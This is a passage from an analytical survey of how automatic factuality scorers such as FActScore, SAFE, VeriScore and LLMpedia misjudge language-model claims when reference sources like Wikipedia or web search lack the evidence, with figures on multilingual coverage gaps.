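The researchers found that few claims were refuted, so they merged refuted and undecided claims into one "unsupported" category for the rest of their experiments. They had also tried asking language models for a three-way verdict, but the models did worse at it. According to the human labels, 135 of the 144 unsupported claims (94%) were undecided, and the other nine had evidence against them.

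These proportions are approximate, because three people labelled 50 of the claims but only one person labelled each of the other 270. Even if the true number of refuted claims were three times as high, about four in five unsupported claims would still be undecided.

In Min and colleagues' sample from PerplexityAI, by contrast, 13 of 30 unsupported claims conflicted with a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Different models and topics may explain part of the gap, but those annotators could also read whole pages about the person, which gave them far more chances to find a contradiction than ten snippets do.

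Some undecided claims are too vague to check. One stated that a journal had published a systematic review about nicotine in 2019, without identifying the review. Others are specific but obscure. Song and colleagues examined 40 unsupported claims from GPT-4o's answers and found no direct evidence against them in the search results. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. They searched extensively and found nothing for or against it. They concede that it is hard to tell with this method whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

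### When the search misses the evidence

A true claim can lose credit even when the web contains the evidence. The retriever may fail to bring back the right passage, or the verifier may misread a passage that it has. These failures compound. Suppose that 95% of true claims appear somewhere on the web, that the search finds the evidence for 85% of these, and that the verifier recognises it 85% of the time. Only 69% of the true claims then count as supported, although the web lacks just 5% of them. (The percentages are made up, but the multiplication is how the losses add up.)

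*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) criticises SAFE for relying on snippets. SAFE can reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table, a footnote or a paragraph far down the page. It can also accept a false claim when an ambiguous snippet seems to match it.

One of their examples shows how the second error could arise. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. A snippet describing SimpleQA could easily look like confirmation, because the dataset exists and its questions are factual. But the SimpleQA paper requires reference answers that don't change over time, so the claim about time-sensitive knowledge is wrong. A checker would learn this only by reading past the snippet.

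HalluHard tests models on legal, scientific, medical and programming questions and requires them to cite sources. Except for programming, its scorer checks each claim as follows:

1. A language model writes a search query and receives five results. It keeps searching, for up to five rounds, until it judges the evidence sufficient.
2. The program opens the most promising sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
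3. It selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words in total.
4. A model decides whether the cited source exists and whether its content backs the claim. If it can't decide, another model with its own search tool takes over.

The researchers compared the full-text scorer with two human annotators on about 120 claims from answers to research questions. The annotators needed around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The full-text scorer agreed with them 87.9% of the time on whether the source backed the claim, and SAFE agreed with them 81.8% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

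The difference between the scorers is about seven claims, which is only suggestive. The claims were also about academic papers, where important details are often deep in the text, so snippets should do worse on them than on almost any other kind of claim.

Song and colleagues found that reading whole pages helped less with more ordinary claims. They opened the pages behind the snippets for 15 claims that annotators had left undecided. This settled only one claim, about the software framework Angular, because a notice at the bottom of the page confirmed that Google maintains it. Two claims were too vague to check. Further searching on the other 12 found weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the rest.

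This is somewhat reassuring about snippets, but with 15 claims, the share that full pages would settle could be as high as about 30%. It also doesn't show whether the remaining claims were false, or true but not written down anywhere the researchers looked.

Longer texts also bring in irrelevant information. In *Give Me More Details*, a 2023 study of evidence for fact-checking, annotators judged that full documents contained enough evidence to settle 82% of claims. But 78% of the documents weren't directly related to the claim, while only 37% of the snippets contained irrelevant information. When annotators then judged the claims, documents had a smaller advantage over snippets than the evidence ratings had suggested.

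Retrieving more snippets doesn't solve the problem either. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) varied the number of snippets per query in a test on 100 claims. Searches with more snippets found more of the relevant evidence, but verdicts were best at ten snippets and got worse beyond that. Song and colleagues' annotators found that results became less useful further down the page. The top result helped to support or contradict the claim 35.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the last result.

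Some newer scorers are designed to provide the benefits of full text without processing all of it. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one called FaStFact, which uses larger chunks of documents as evidence and skips the search when the model is already confident about a claim. Skipping the search saves time, but the score then depends partly on the model's memory, as in Bang and colleagues' keratin example.

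### When the verifier misreads the evidence

When a scorer disagrees with people who can search freely, the fault could lie in its searching or in its reading of the results. To test the reading alone, Amatya and colleagues gave annotators the same evidence as VeriScore. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims using up to ten web search results for each, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, running their own searches or using their own knowledge. If the results neither supported nor contradicted a claim, they chose "Cannot tell from evidence", which counted as unsupported in the comparison.

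Where both annotators gave the same label, they agreed with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. They judged that the snippets supported about a third of the rejected claims, and that the verifier had missed this support.

This error is large, and it lowers scores. For the untrained model in the study, VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in an average biography, or 43%. If the audit's rates held for all of these claims, the search results would support about 17 of them, or 62%. In the FActScore tests, ChatGPT mostly erred in the other direction.

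That figure is only a rough guide. The audit deliberately included as many irrelevant claims as relevant ones, whereas most claims in real answers are relevant. The annotators were also among the paper's authors, and they agreed with each other only 78% of the time. The 97% and 65% figures exclude the claims they disagreed on, which were presumably the hardest to judge. Even so, a rate of wrong rejections well below 35% would still matter, because VeriScore rejected more than half of the claims in these biographies.

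The 65% doesn't directly measure truth, because the annotators had to agree with VeriScore's rejection of a true claim if the ten results didn't cover it. If the snippets are accurate, at least 35% of the rejected claims are true, since the annotators found support for that many, and the share is higher if any of the others are true but missing from the results. Amatya and colleagues therefore treat VeriScore's precision as an underestimate.

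### Why the same claim can get different evidence

Google's results change over time, unlike FActScore's fixed copy of Wikipedia from April 2023. Pages appear, change and disappear, and search companies adjust their rankings. If scoring uses only the top ten results, a page that drops from tenth place to eleventh is left out.

Results can vary even over a short series of identical searches. *Automated Query Generation for Evidence Collection from Web Search Engines* (2023) describes a set of claims for which annotators had found a useful web page in Bing's first page of results. When the researchers ran the same queries 12 times, the results sometimes didn't include that web page. They kept only the claims for which it appeared in at least half the runs.

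The date also affects whether a claim is true. Zhuang gives the example "Universal Studios features a Madagascar Zone", which was once true but was false by 2024. A search may still return an old page that supports it. Up-to-date results cause the opposite problem for a model with older training data, as in the Olympics example.

One remedy is to save the search results. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific knowledge in language models, limits searches to pages from before 15 April 2026. It stores each query with its results so that anyone can repeat the scoring on the same evidence. This works well for answers that have already been scored. But a new model will make new claims, which need live searches. The date limit keeps out later pages, but it can't restore pages that have since been deleted or the ranking that Google used in April.

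Small changes in how a claim is worded can also change the evidence a search returns. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) examined Google Fact Check, a search engine for articles by fact-checkers, using 1,000 false claims about COVID-19. Rewording a claim was likely to bring up different articles. The results Google supplied to software also didn't always match those on its website, so a person who repeats a search by hand may not get the results the program received.

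VeriScore uses each claim as the search query, so its results can also change with the claim's wording, though ordinary Google Search may be less sensitive to this. A language model writes the claims, and it doesn't always split the same answer in the same way. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

Many of these differences average out over a large test. Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice with SAFE on 64 questions, and its average F1@100 differed by only 1.5 points. But the uncertainty range for that difference was about −2 to +5 points, wide enough that a modest improvement could be missed or could appear where there was none. They got a more precise comparison by scoring both models in one session, on the same questions and with the search system in the same state.

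Replacing the search engine altogether is a bigger change, though its effect can appear small. *FactAlign* (2024), which presents a method for training models to be more factual, replaced Google with a Wikipedia retriever inside SAFE to save money. The modified version's results correlated with the original's at 0.93 for the number of supported claims per answer and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. The paper concludes that the swap had very little effect.

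Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Long answers tend to have more supported and more unsupported claims whichever source the scorer uses, so length alone would produce some correlation. Two scorers' results can also correlate closely even when one scorer gives much lower scores, as happened with the versions of FActScore. When Amatya and colleagues checked individual biography claims against both sources, passages from the subject's Wikipedia page supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

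## True claims that the source does not contain

A model loses as much credit for a true claim that the reference source lacks as for a claim it made up. How much this lowers a score depends on how many of the model's claims are true and how often the scorer confirms the true ones.

### The size of the penalty

Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true. Let t be the chance that the scorer marks a true claim as supported, and f the chance that it marks a false claim as supported. The expected score is

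M = pt + (1 − p)f

The first term counts the true claims that pass, and the second counts the false ones that pass. Subtracting M from p gives the penalty, which is the distance between the score and the true share:

p − M = p(1 − t) − (1 − p)f

This formula for the gap between automatic and human scores is much like the earlier one, except that rejecting a true claim missing from Wikipedia now counts as an error. It counted as correct before because the human verdicts were also based on Wikipedia.

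As in the earlier example about web search, t is roughly a product of three chances:

t ≈ coverage × retrieval × verifier success

The product is approximate because a verifier sometimes accepts a true claim without evidence, as may have happened with the keratin claim in HalluLens. In the web search example, coverage of 95% gave a t of 69%. If coverage were 40%, t would be 29%, and even a perfect search and verifier could raise it only to 40%.

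*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a study of which training data make models more factual, states in a footnote its assumption that each reference document contains all relevant information about its subject. The documents are Wikipedia pages for people and medical terms, and plot summaries for books and films. The assumption is weakest for plots, because a novel has far more events than its summary. One small model from Mistral scored 13.6% on plots before any extra training, compared with 29.6% on biographies, and some of the rejected plot details may well have been in the books. However, Llama 2 did better on plots (47.4%) than on biographies (31.6%), so short summaries can't fully explain the Mistral model's lower score on plots.

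*EAVer* (2026), which presents a checker that decides when to search, reports a measure close to f called the False Support Rate. This is the share of claims whose correct label is "unsupported" that the checker labels "supported". It differs slightly from f because an unsupported claim can still be true.

The two models in the next table are invented. Model A writes about obscure subjects and gets 90% of its claims right. Model B writes about famous ones and gets 75% right. The value of f is 2% for both.

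| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of claims (p) | 90% | 75% |
| Chance that a true claim passes (t) | 50% | 95% |
| Score from true claims (pt) | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Score from false claims ((1 − p)f) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Measured score (M) | 45% | 72% |
| Chance that an unsupported claim is true | 82% | 13% |

The score puts the less accurate model 27 points ahead. The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that a claim is true once the scorer has rejected it:

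P(true | unsupported) = p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Out of 1,000 claims by model A, the scorer rejects 450 true ones and 98 false ones, so 82% of the rejected claims are true. Out of 1,000 by model B, it rejects about 38 true ones and 245 false ones, so only 13% are true. An "unsupported" verdict on a claim by model A therefore usually reflects a gap in the source, while for model B it usually reflects a mistake by the model. A "supported" verdict means nearly the same thing for both models, since more than 99% of the claims that pass are true.

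The example uses a large difference in t, but a smaller one would also reverse the ranking. The score can be rewritten as M = f + p(t − f). If t is 95% for model B, model A scores lower than B if its own t is below about 80%. If t is the same for both, the more accurate model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks. With t at 50%, a true lead of 15 points becomes a measured lead of about 7.

Asking every model the same questions makes t more similar across models, but not equal, because their answers still include different details. Adding accurate but obscure details to a biography, for example, lowers a model's t.

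### How often a rejected claim turns out to be true

Min and colleagues knew that gaps in Wikipedia could lead to true claims being penalised, especially claims about little-known people. They checked other sources for 30 claims that Wikipedia didn't support and found support for three. They concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information available on the web.

With only 30 claims checked, the share of Not-supported claims that are true could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. In the original human study, annotators marked about 32% of the claims in ChatGPT's answers Not-supported. If 10% of those were true, ChatGPT's score should have been about three points higher, and if 27% were true, about nine points higher. The other 27 claims in the check may also include true ones, since failing to find support on the web doesn't prove a claim false.

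The rate can be much higher when the source is narrower. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tests AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task in several steps, on financial requests. Its audit first compares each claim in an agent's answer with the trace, the record of what the agent did and found. If the trace doesn't settle the claim, the auditor looks for further evidence. Between 42.72% and 91.45% of the claims that failed the first check passed the second. For example, a correct revenue figure would fail the first check if the agent remembered it without looking it up.

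A trace covers a single working session, so coverage is low and many true claims fail. Financial figures are also easier to confirm than details of a minor actor's life. The chance that a rejected claim is true depends on the source and the model, as it does for models A and B, so the two studies don't conflict. A rate measured for one scorer can't be applied to another.

### A million articles written from memory

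Measuring how support changes as subjects become more obscure requires a lot of text about subjects that nobody chose for being well documented. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) produced such text by having GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write an encyclopedia from memory. The first article was about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who headed a wartime science office. The model then wrote articles on the subjects linked from each article, after filters had removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer". The process stopped at about a million articles. An article's depth is the number of links between it and the one on Bush.

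They checked a sample of the articles against Wikipedia as follows:

1. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten claims from the article.
2. A program fetches the full Wikipedia page for the subject. It searches only by the subject's name, so the article's wording can't influence the evidence.
3. GPT-4.1-nano labels each claim supported, refuted or undecided.

Saeed and Razniewski took care to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it does not address. The instructions allow a "refuted" verdict only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the claim is that a school opened in 1920, a page that gives the year as 1850 refutes it, but a page that mentions only the school's location leaves it undecided. A program also changes a verdict from refuted to undecided if the explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention",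 which happened for 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini. The percentages cover only articles whose subject has a Wikipedia page.

| Depth | Articles sampled | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 200 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
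| 4 | 200 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 200 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample, any depth | 1,000 | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

Wikipedia had a page for 56.7% of the subjects in the random sample. For those subjects, undecided claims outnumbered refuted ones by about 25 to 1, an even higher ratio than VeriScore's. The share of claims supported fell from 94% at depth 1 to 56% at depth 6, while the share refuted never rose above 2%. The depth 1 figure comes from only ten articles, but the decline is just as clear from depth 2 onwards.

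One annotator reviewed 99 of the verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the supported, 27 of the refuted and 31 of the undecided verdicts. The annotator saw each verdict before judging it, which probably raised agreement somewhat. Even so, most undecided verdicts seem to describe accurately what the Wikipedia page contains. It is much harder to tell whether the undecided claims are true.

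### Missing coverage or invention

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the low score is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem". In their view, GPT-5-mini doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects, and the evidence omits true claims that the model makes.

Some of their results do point to gaps in Wikipedia's coverage. They searched a curated set of other websites, including encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies, for the 433 subjects in the random sample that had no Wikipedia page. They found usable pages for 311 of them, and those pages supported 57.6% of the claims. A scorer that used only Wikipedia and gave zero to articles on missing subjects would score the whole sample at about 39%. Counting the claims the other websites support raises this to about 57%.

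*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the encyclopedia's public website, shows the effect in an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supports four of the article's ten claims and leaves six undecided. The other websites support five of those six. This academic conference is well documented, though, and on subjects missing from Wikipedia the other websites still left 41.8% of claims undecided.

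The low refutation rate is much weaker evidence, because reference pages seldom deny things that never happened. Let q be the chance that the source contradicts a false claim. If the verdicts are accurate, then

refuted share = (1 − p)q

The refuted share in the random sample was 1.2%, and different values of q turn this into very different amounts of falsehood.

| Chance that the source contradicts a false claim (q) | False claims, as a share of all claims | False claims, as a share of undecided claims |
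|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4% | 4% |
| 20% | 6% | 16% |
| 10% | 12% | 35% |
| 5% | 24% | 75% |

Nobody has measured q for these articles, but earlier samples give some idea of how much it varies. In the PerplexityAI sample, 13 of 30 unsupported claims conflicted with a sentence in Wikipedia. Assuming Wikipedia was right, at most 30 claims in that sample were false, so q was at least about 43%. If q were that high here, the coverage explanation would be largely correct. For VeriScore's labelled claims, where 9 of 144 conflicted with the evidence, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 6%. If q were 6% here, well over half of the undecided claims in the random sample would be false.

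PerplexityAI wrote from search results, so many of its errors were garbled dates and names, which a page can easily contradict. Because GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, its invented details would more often be things that no page mentions, which suggests a lower q.

The flat refutation rate at greater depth is also inconclusive. Obscure subjects tend to have shorter pages, and a short page contains fewer statements that could contradict a false claim. Suppose that 5% of claims are false at depth 2 and pages contradict 22% of those, while 25% are false at depth 6 and pages contradict 4% of those. The refuted shares would be 1.1% and 1.0%, which are the published figures, even though the share of false claims would be five times as high at depth 6.

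Comparing models on the same subjects partly avoids this problem, because their claims are checked against the same Wikipedia pages. Saeed and Razniewski also had Llama 3.3 write an encyclopedia and compared the models on 1,000 subjects both had covered. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 79.1% of Llama's. Most of the rest were undecided, about one in ten of GPT-5-mini's claims and at least one in six of Llama's. Gaps in the Wikipedia pages can't explain this difference by themselves.

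Llama may have included more details that are true but obscure. But among claims that the Wikipedia pages either supported or refuted, 4.8% of Llama's were refuted, compared with 1.5% of GPT-5-mini's. Llama therefore probably also made more mistakes in the claims that couldn't be checked against the pages.

A smaller test with GPT-5-mini alone supports the same conclusion. When the model drafted a fact sheet before writing, refuted claims fell from 4.5% to 3.6% and undecided claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4%. When it had more room to reason instead, the two rates rose to 8.2% and 7.3%. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the harm from longer reasoning to "extra speculative detail". Undecided claims rose and fell with the errors, which would be odd if they were mostly true claims missing from Wikipedia. The articles in each setting weren't necessarily about the same subjects, so this evidence supports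 the conclusion but doesn't prove it.

Most likely, many of the undecided claims are true, but the model invented more than the 1.2% suggests. Saeed and Razniewski are more careful in the companion paper, where they describe the undecided claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell", although they repeat the coverage explanation a few pages later. They also warn that some articles may be about people or things that don't exist, so some of the 43.3% of subjects without a Wikipedia page may be missing because the model made them up. The likeliest candidates are the 122 subjects that also have no usable page on the other websites.

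Some evaluators reverse the closed-world assumption. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reporting, raters mark a claim false only when the evidence clearly contradicts it, and true otherwise, even if it is ambiguous or disputed. Under this rule, the random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles would score about 99% instead of 68%, and the articles at depth 6, the most obscure, would score 99% instead of 56%. If the verdicts are right and the sources accurate, the true share lies between the two scores, which are 43 points apart at depth 6.

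### Swapping the web for Wikipedia

Another way to study coverage is to check the same claims against a different source. Amatya and colleagues did this with the biographies from their comparison of training methods. After checking each claim against ten web search results, they used the same verifier to check it against the subject's page in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. A keyword-matching program split the page into 25-word windows and picked the most relevant ones.

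Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web. Scoring the same answers against Wikipedia instead of web results lowered precision by about 20 points for every model that wrote answers of normal length. The untrained model, which scored 35% against web results, lost more than half its score.

The ranking also changed. Against web results, the untrained model had slightly higher precision than two other versions, one trained with FLAME and the other with FactGRPO, a method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Against Wikipedia, both trained versions had higher precision than the untrained model, and the difference was statistically significant for FactGRPO.

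This is less dramatic than the reversal between models A and B, because the differences against web results were too small to be meaningful. But a team that checked only against Wikipedia could still report that FactGRPO had made the model more precise on biographies, when web search would have shown no meaningful improvement.

One possible explanation is that the trained versions dropped mostly details that the web contains but Wikipedia lacks. They made fewer claims, 25.4 per biography for FactGRPO and 23.5 for FLAME, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Under the formula, dropping such details would raise their t against Wikipedia without making them more truthful. Testing this would require comparing the dropped claims, which Amatya and colleagues don't do.

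The two-fifths figure shouldn't be read as Wikipedia's coverage of true claims, for several reasons:

- **Only one page.** The check covered the subject's own page, so it missed facts elsewhere in Wikipedia, such as Zamfir Arbore's job at *Românul*.
- **Off-topic claims.** Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that garden designers consider the soil type. Web results supported this, but a page about Suarez would have no reason to mention it. Such claims explain only a small part of the gap. For the untrained model, the relevance filter removed 1.4 of the 12.0 web-supported claims per biography, and Wikipedia failed to support about seven.
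- **Misread passages.** In the human audit, annotators also judged claims from Wikipedia passages. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 78% of the verifier's rejections and 76% of its acceptances. If those rates and the audit's rates for web evidence held for all claims, Wikipedia would support about half as many claims as the web, instead of two fifths. The audit sample wasn't representative, so this is a rough estimate.

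A large gap remains even after these allowances. *FactAlign*, by contrast, found that replacing Google with Wikipedia inside SAFE made very little difference. That finding was based on correlations, which can be high even when one source gives much lower scores.

However, Amatya and colleagues also ran a more direct test, which favours *FactAlign*. They compared the released *FactAlign* model with the model it was trained from, using 190 questions of the kind in the original paper. The trained model led by 2.68 points on F1@100 when checked against web results, and by 3.13 points when checked against an index of 33 million Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia figure falls within the uncertainty range for the web figure, 1.28 to 4.15, so the measured benefit of training was practically the same with either source.

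The prompts may account for much of the disagreement. *FactAlign* used LongFact, a set of questions about specific objects in 38 topics, and created its own training questions in the same way, by having GPT-4 Turbo write 30 for each topic. A language model prompted to write a question will probably choose a widely documented subject, so both Wikipedia and the web are likely to contain most of the facts. The biography prompts, by contrast, include people such as Diego Suarez and the artist Kubota Beisen, whose only encyclopedia entry may be a short Wikipedia page.

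The searches also differed. For *FactAlign*, a language model wrote up to two queries per claim and searched the whole of Wikipedia with ColBERT, a retriever that compares meanings as well as words. Amatya and colleagues searched one page by keyword. Nobody has checked the biographies against the whole of Wikipedia with the better retriever, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the people and how much from the search.

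A broader source doesn't always support more claims. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write articles on 1,000 of the most heavily edited subjects in Wikipedia, then checked claims from these articles against both Wikipedia and their set of other websites. This time Wikipedia supported more of the claims than the other websites did.

| Study | Subjects | Evidence from Wikipedia | Evidence from the web | Effect of using Wikipedia instead of the web |
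|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues | People, many of them little known | Passages from the person's own page | Ten search results for each claim | Precision about 20 points lower |
| *FactAlign* | Objects in 38 topics | Passages from all of Wikipedia | Google results for each claim | Very little, judging by correlations |
| Saeed and Razniewski | 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects | The full page | Up to three pages for each subject | Support about 10 points higher |

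In the last row, support was 86.0% against Wikipedia and 76.3% against the other websites. The scorer read at most three web pages per subject, chosen by the subject's name alone. A long, well-kept Wikipedia page can easily cover more of an article's claims than those pages do, even though the web as a whole surely contains more about these subjects than Wikipedia does.

The same test included articles from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. GPT-5-mini's articles scored 6.9 points higher than Grokipedia's when checked against Wikipedia, but only 2.9 points higher when checked against the other websites.

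Researchers had found this dependence on the source before scores such as FActScore existed. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) tested claim-checking software with several reference sources and concluded that none was best for every task. Google was often a reasonable default, but sources better suited to the subject worked better on half of the tasks. The software rarely confused supported claims with refuted ones. Most of its errors occurred because it lacked the evidence to decide either way.

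On Fool Me Twice, one of the tasks, Google gave the best results and Wikipedia came second, even though Wikipedia was the task's designated source. The study attributes the errors on this task mainly to the retriever missing evidence. A team that moves from Wikipedia to a larger source may therefore gain little unless its retriever can find the additional evidence.

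## Whose facts the reference sources leave out

Reference sources cover some subjects far better than others, so the penalty for true claims that a source lacks falls mainly on answers about poorly covered subjects. Min and colleagues' results for 183 people, sorted by prominence, are consistent with this. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known, and InstructGPT and PerplexityAI also scored lower on lesser-known people.

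ChatGPT's lower scores for obscure people have two possible causes. It may have learned less about them and so make more false claims, or their Wikipedia pages may contain less, so that more of its true claims fail the check. The two causes usually occur together, because when little has been written about a person, a model has little text to learn from and a scorer has little to check against. Measuring prominence from Wikipedia strengthens the link. The rarest group had fewer than 100 mentions in Wikipedia and fewer than 100 page views, and a radio presenter famous across northern Nigeria could easily fall into it.

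Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims against the whole web and found that 10% were true. These claims help to separate the causes because they all came from ChatGPT's biographies of people in the two rarest groups. If 10% of the rejected claims about the least-known people were true, about 24% of ChatGPT's claims about them would be true, instead of 16%. If 27% of the rejected claims were true, which is the top of the plausible range, the figure would be about 39%. Both figures are far below 80%, so most of the fall probably comes from ChatGPT making things up, unless the web also lacks many true facts about these people.

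PerplexityAI's results suggest the same. It wrote from search results, so it depended less on facts learned in training. Its score fell by half between the best-known and least-known people, while ChatGPT's fell by four fifths. The remaining drop could come from short Wikipedia pages, but also from poor search results or results about the wrong person, as with John Estes.

A cleaner test would change only the page. An evaluator could score biographies of famous people against their full pages, cut the pages to the length of an obscure person's, and score the same biographies again. Any drop in scores would come from the shorter pages. In a separate test, the evaluator could score different models against the same pages.

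### The same answers against shorter articles

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, came close to running both tests while adapting FActScore to nine languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. Their software translates each answer into English and checks it against English Wikipedia. They used one reference for all nine languages because the Wikipedias differ too much in size for scores from different ones to be comparable. Translation had little effect on the scores. When they translated human-labelled biographies into the other eight languages and scored them, the average stayed within about four points of the human score.

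For 157 people from the original FActScore study, they then replaced the reference, the English Wikipedia article, with a translated article from each of the other Wikipedias. With the English article, the estimated score almost matched the human score. The errors were larger with French, Spanish and German articles, and larger again with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. The error fell roughly linearly as article length increased.

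This is good evidence that a thin page distorts a score even when the answers stay the same. The test was imperfect, though, because each language covered only the people who had an article in it, and the translations may have added mistakes. The human labels also came from English Wikipedia, so if a Korean article confirmed a true claim that the English one lacked, the result would count as an error.

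Combining articles reduced the error. It was close to zero with all the European articles or all the non-English ones, but still about 20 points with the Asian ones. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the larger combinations may do well partly because they overlap so much with English Wikipedia.

The researchers also compared the lengths of articles about the same people in different languages. For each language, they chose 100 people who had a very long article in that language and also had one in English.

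| Language | Average local article, in English words | Average English article, in words | Local length as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,519 | 5,724 | 61% |
| Chinese | 2,879 | 4,938 | 58% |
| French | 3,617 | 6,570 | 55% |
| Arabic | 2,829 | 5,648 | 50% |
| Spanish | 3,354 | 6,896 | 49% |
| Bengali | 2,772 | 5,830 | 48% |
| Korean | 1,521 | 5,144 | 30% |
| Swahili | 866 | 5,003 | 17% |

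These are some of the best-covered people in each language, mostly famous politicians, religious figures, athletes and singers. The selection leaves out anyone with a long article in the local language but none in English, so it can't show how often English Wikipedia is the less detailed source.

Shafayat and colleagues had several models write biographies of each country's president or head of state in 2015. The scorer checked biographies in every language against the same English Wikipedia pages. GPT-3.5 scored 57% in English and 12% in Bengali, while a version of GPT-4 scored 62% and 58%. Because both models were scored against the same pages, gaps in Wikipedia can't explain GPT-3.5's low score in Bengali. Most of the difference between the two Bengali scores must come from the models' ability to write accurate biographies in that language.

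The regional results are less clear. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more accurate about American and European leaders in nearly every language. In English, it scored 63.2% on leaders from the Americas, 61.3% on Asian leaders, and 60.7% on both African and European leaders. Scores within a language typically varied by about nine points, so with a few dozen leaders per continent, the 2.5-point gap in English could easily be chance. In Swahili, African leaders had the highest average.

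National leaders are also a poor choice for finding gaps in coverage, since they are among the best-documented people in any country. A test on mayors or novelists might show much larger regional differences.

### Checking answers against the local Wikipedia

In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had six open models write biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. They scored each biography against the Wikipedia summary in its own language, then translated the biography into English and scored it against the English summary. They grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

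| Languages | Score against English Wikipedia | Score against the local Wikipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% | 1.5 points |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Japanese | 69.3% | 58.5% | 10.8 points |
| Medium-resource, such as Turkish and Hindi | 61.3% | 47.8% | 13.5 points |
| Low-resource, such as Tamil and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% | 3.2 points |

The English row indicates roughly how large the noise is, because both of its scores use English Wikipedia as the reference. The differences of 11 to 14 points for the middle two groups are much larger. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the quality of the local pages may explain them, but the verifier's skill in the language it was reading also varied. The verifier, a small Mistral model, read English when the reference was English Wikipedia and the local language otherwise. It often translated claims into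 English without being told to.

The low-resource languages show the smallest difference of the three groups, though they should show the largest if thin pages were the whole explanation. Fewer of the claims in these languages may have been true, so fewer could be wrongly rejected because a page was thin. A verifier that handles Tamil or Swahili poorly may also accept claims it should reject. The table therefore shows that the choice of reference greatly affects the scores, but not how large the coverage gap is in any one language.

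The biographies were also about unusually well-covered people, because everyone on the list had a page in all 19 languages. The list leans heavily towards American citizens and English speakers.

Wikipedia's other language editions contain some content that English Wikipedia lacks. Chataigner and colleagues scored Wikipedia's own summaries, in English and other languages, against English Wikipedia. The English summaries usually scored 90% to 100%, and the others scored much lower. Some of that gap must come from translation and verifier errors, but some of the local content either conflicts with English Wikipedia or doesn't appear there. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a study of knowledge differences between languages, likewise describes articles on the same subject as containing local knowledge from the separate communities that write them.

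Using English Wikipedia for every language makes scores comparable across languages, but a model that answers in Korean and draws on Korean sources can lose credit for a true detail that appears only in the Korean Wikipedia article.

### Missing articles, short articles and missing facts

Missing articles and short articles affect a score differently. FActScore asks only about people who have a Wikipedia page, so a model's errors about anyone else don't lower its score. When a person's page is short, the model is still tested on that person, and true claims that the page omits are marked as unsupported. If Wikipedia's gaps are mostly missing articles, a model's score can be high without measuring its accuracy about the people Wikipedia leaves out.

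The number of Wikipedia articles varies widely between languages in the statistics that Chataigner and colleagues used to choose their languages. The fourth column below divides their article counts by their speaker counts.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Wikipedia articles (thousands) | Articles per 1,000 speakers | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,456 | 6,832 | 4.7 | 46.45% |
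| Polish | 41 | 1,620 | 40 | 1.76% |
| Japanese | 123 | 1,419 | 12 | 5.09% |
| Arabic | 274 | 1,235 | 4.5 | 0.59% |
| Swahili | 72 | 80 | 1.1 | 0.008% |
| Bengali | 273 | 154 | 0.6 | 0.10% |
| Hindi | 610 | 162 | 0.3 | 0.18% |

Polish Wikipedia has about 150 times as many articles per speaker as Hindi Wikipedia. But article counts don't show how much each article contains, and a language can have many very short ones.

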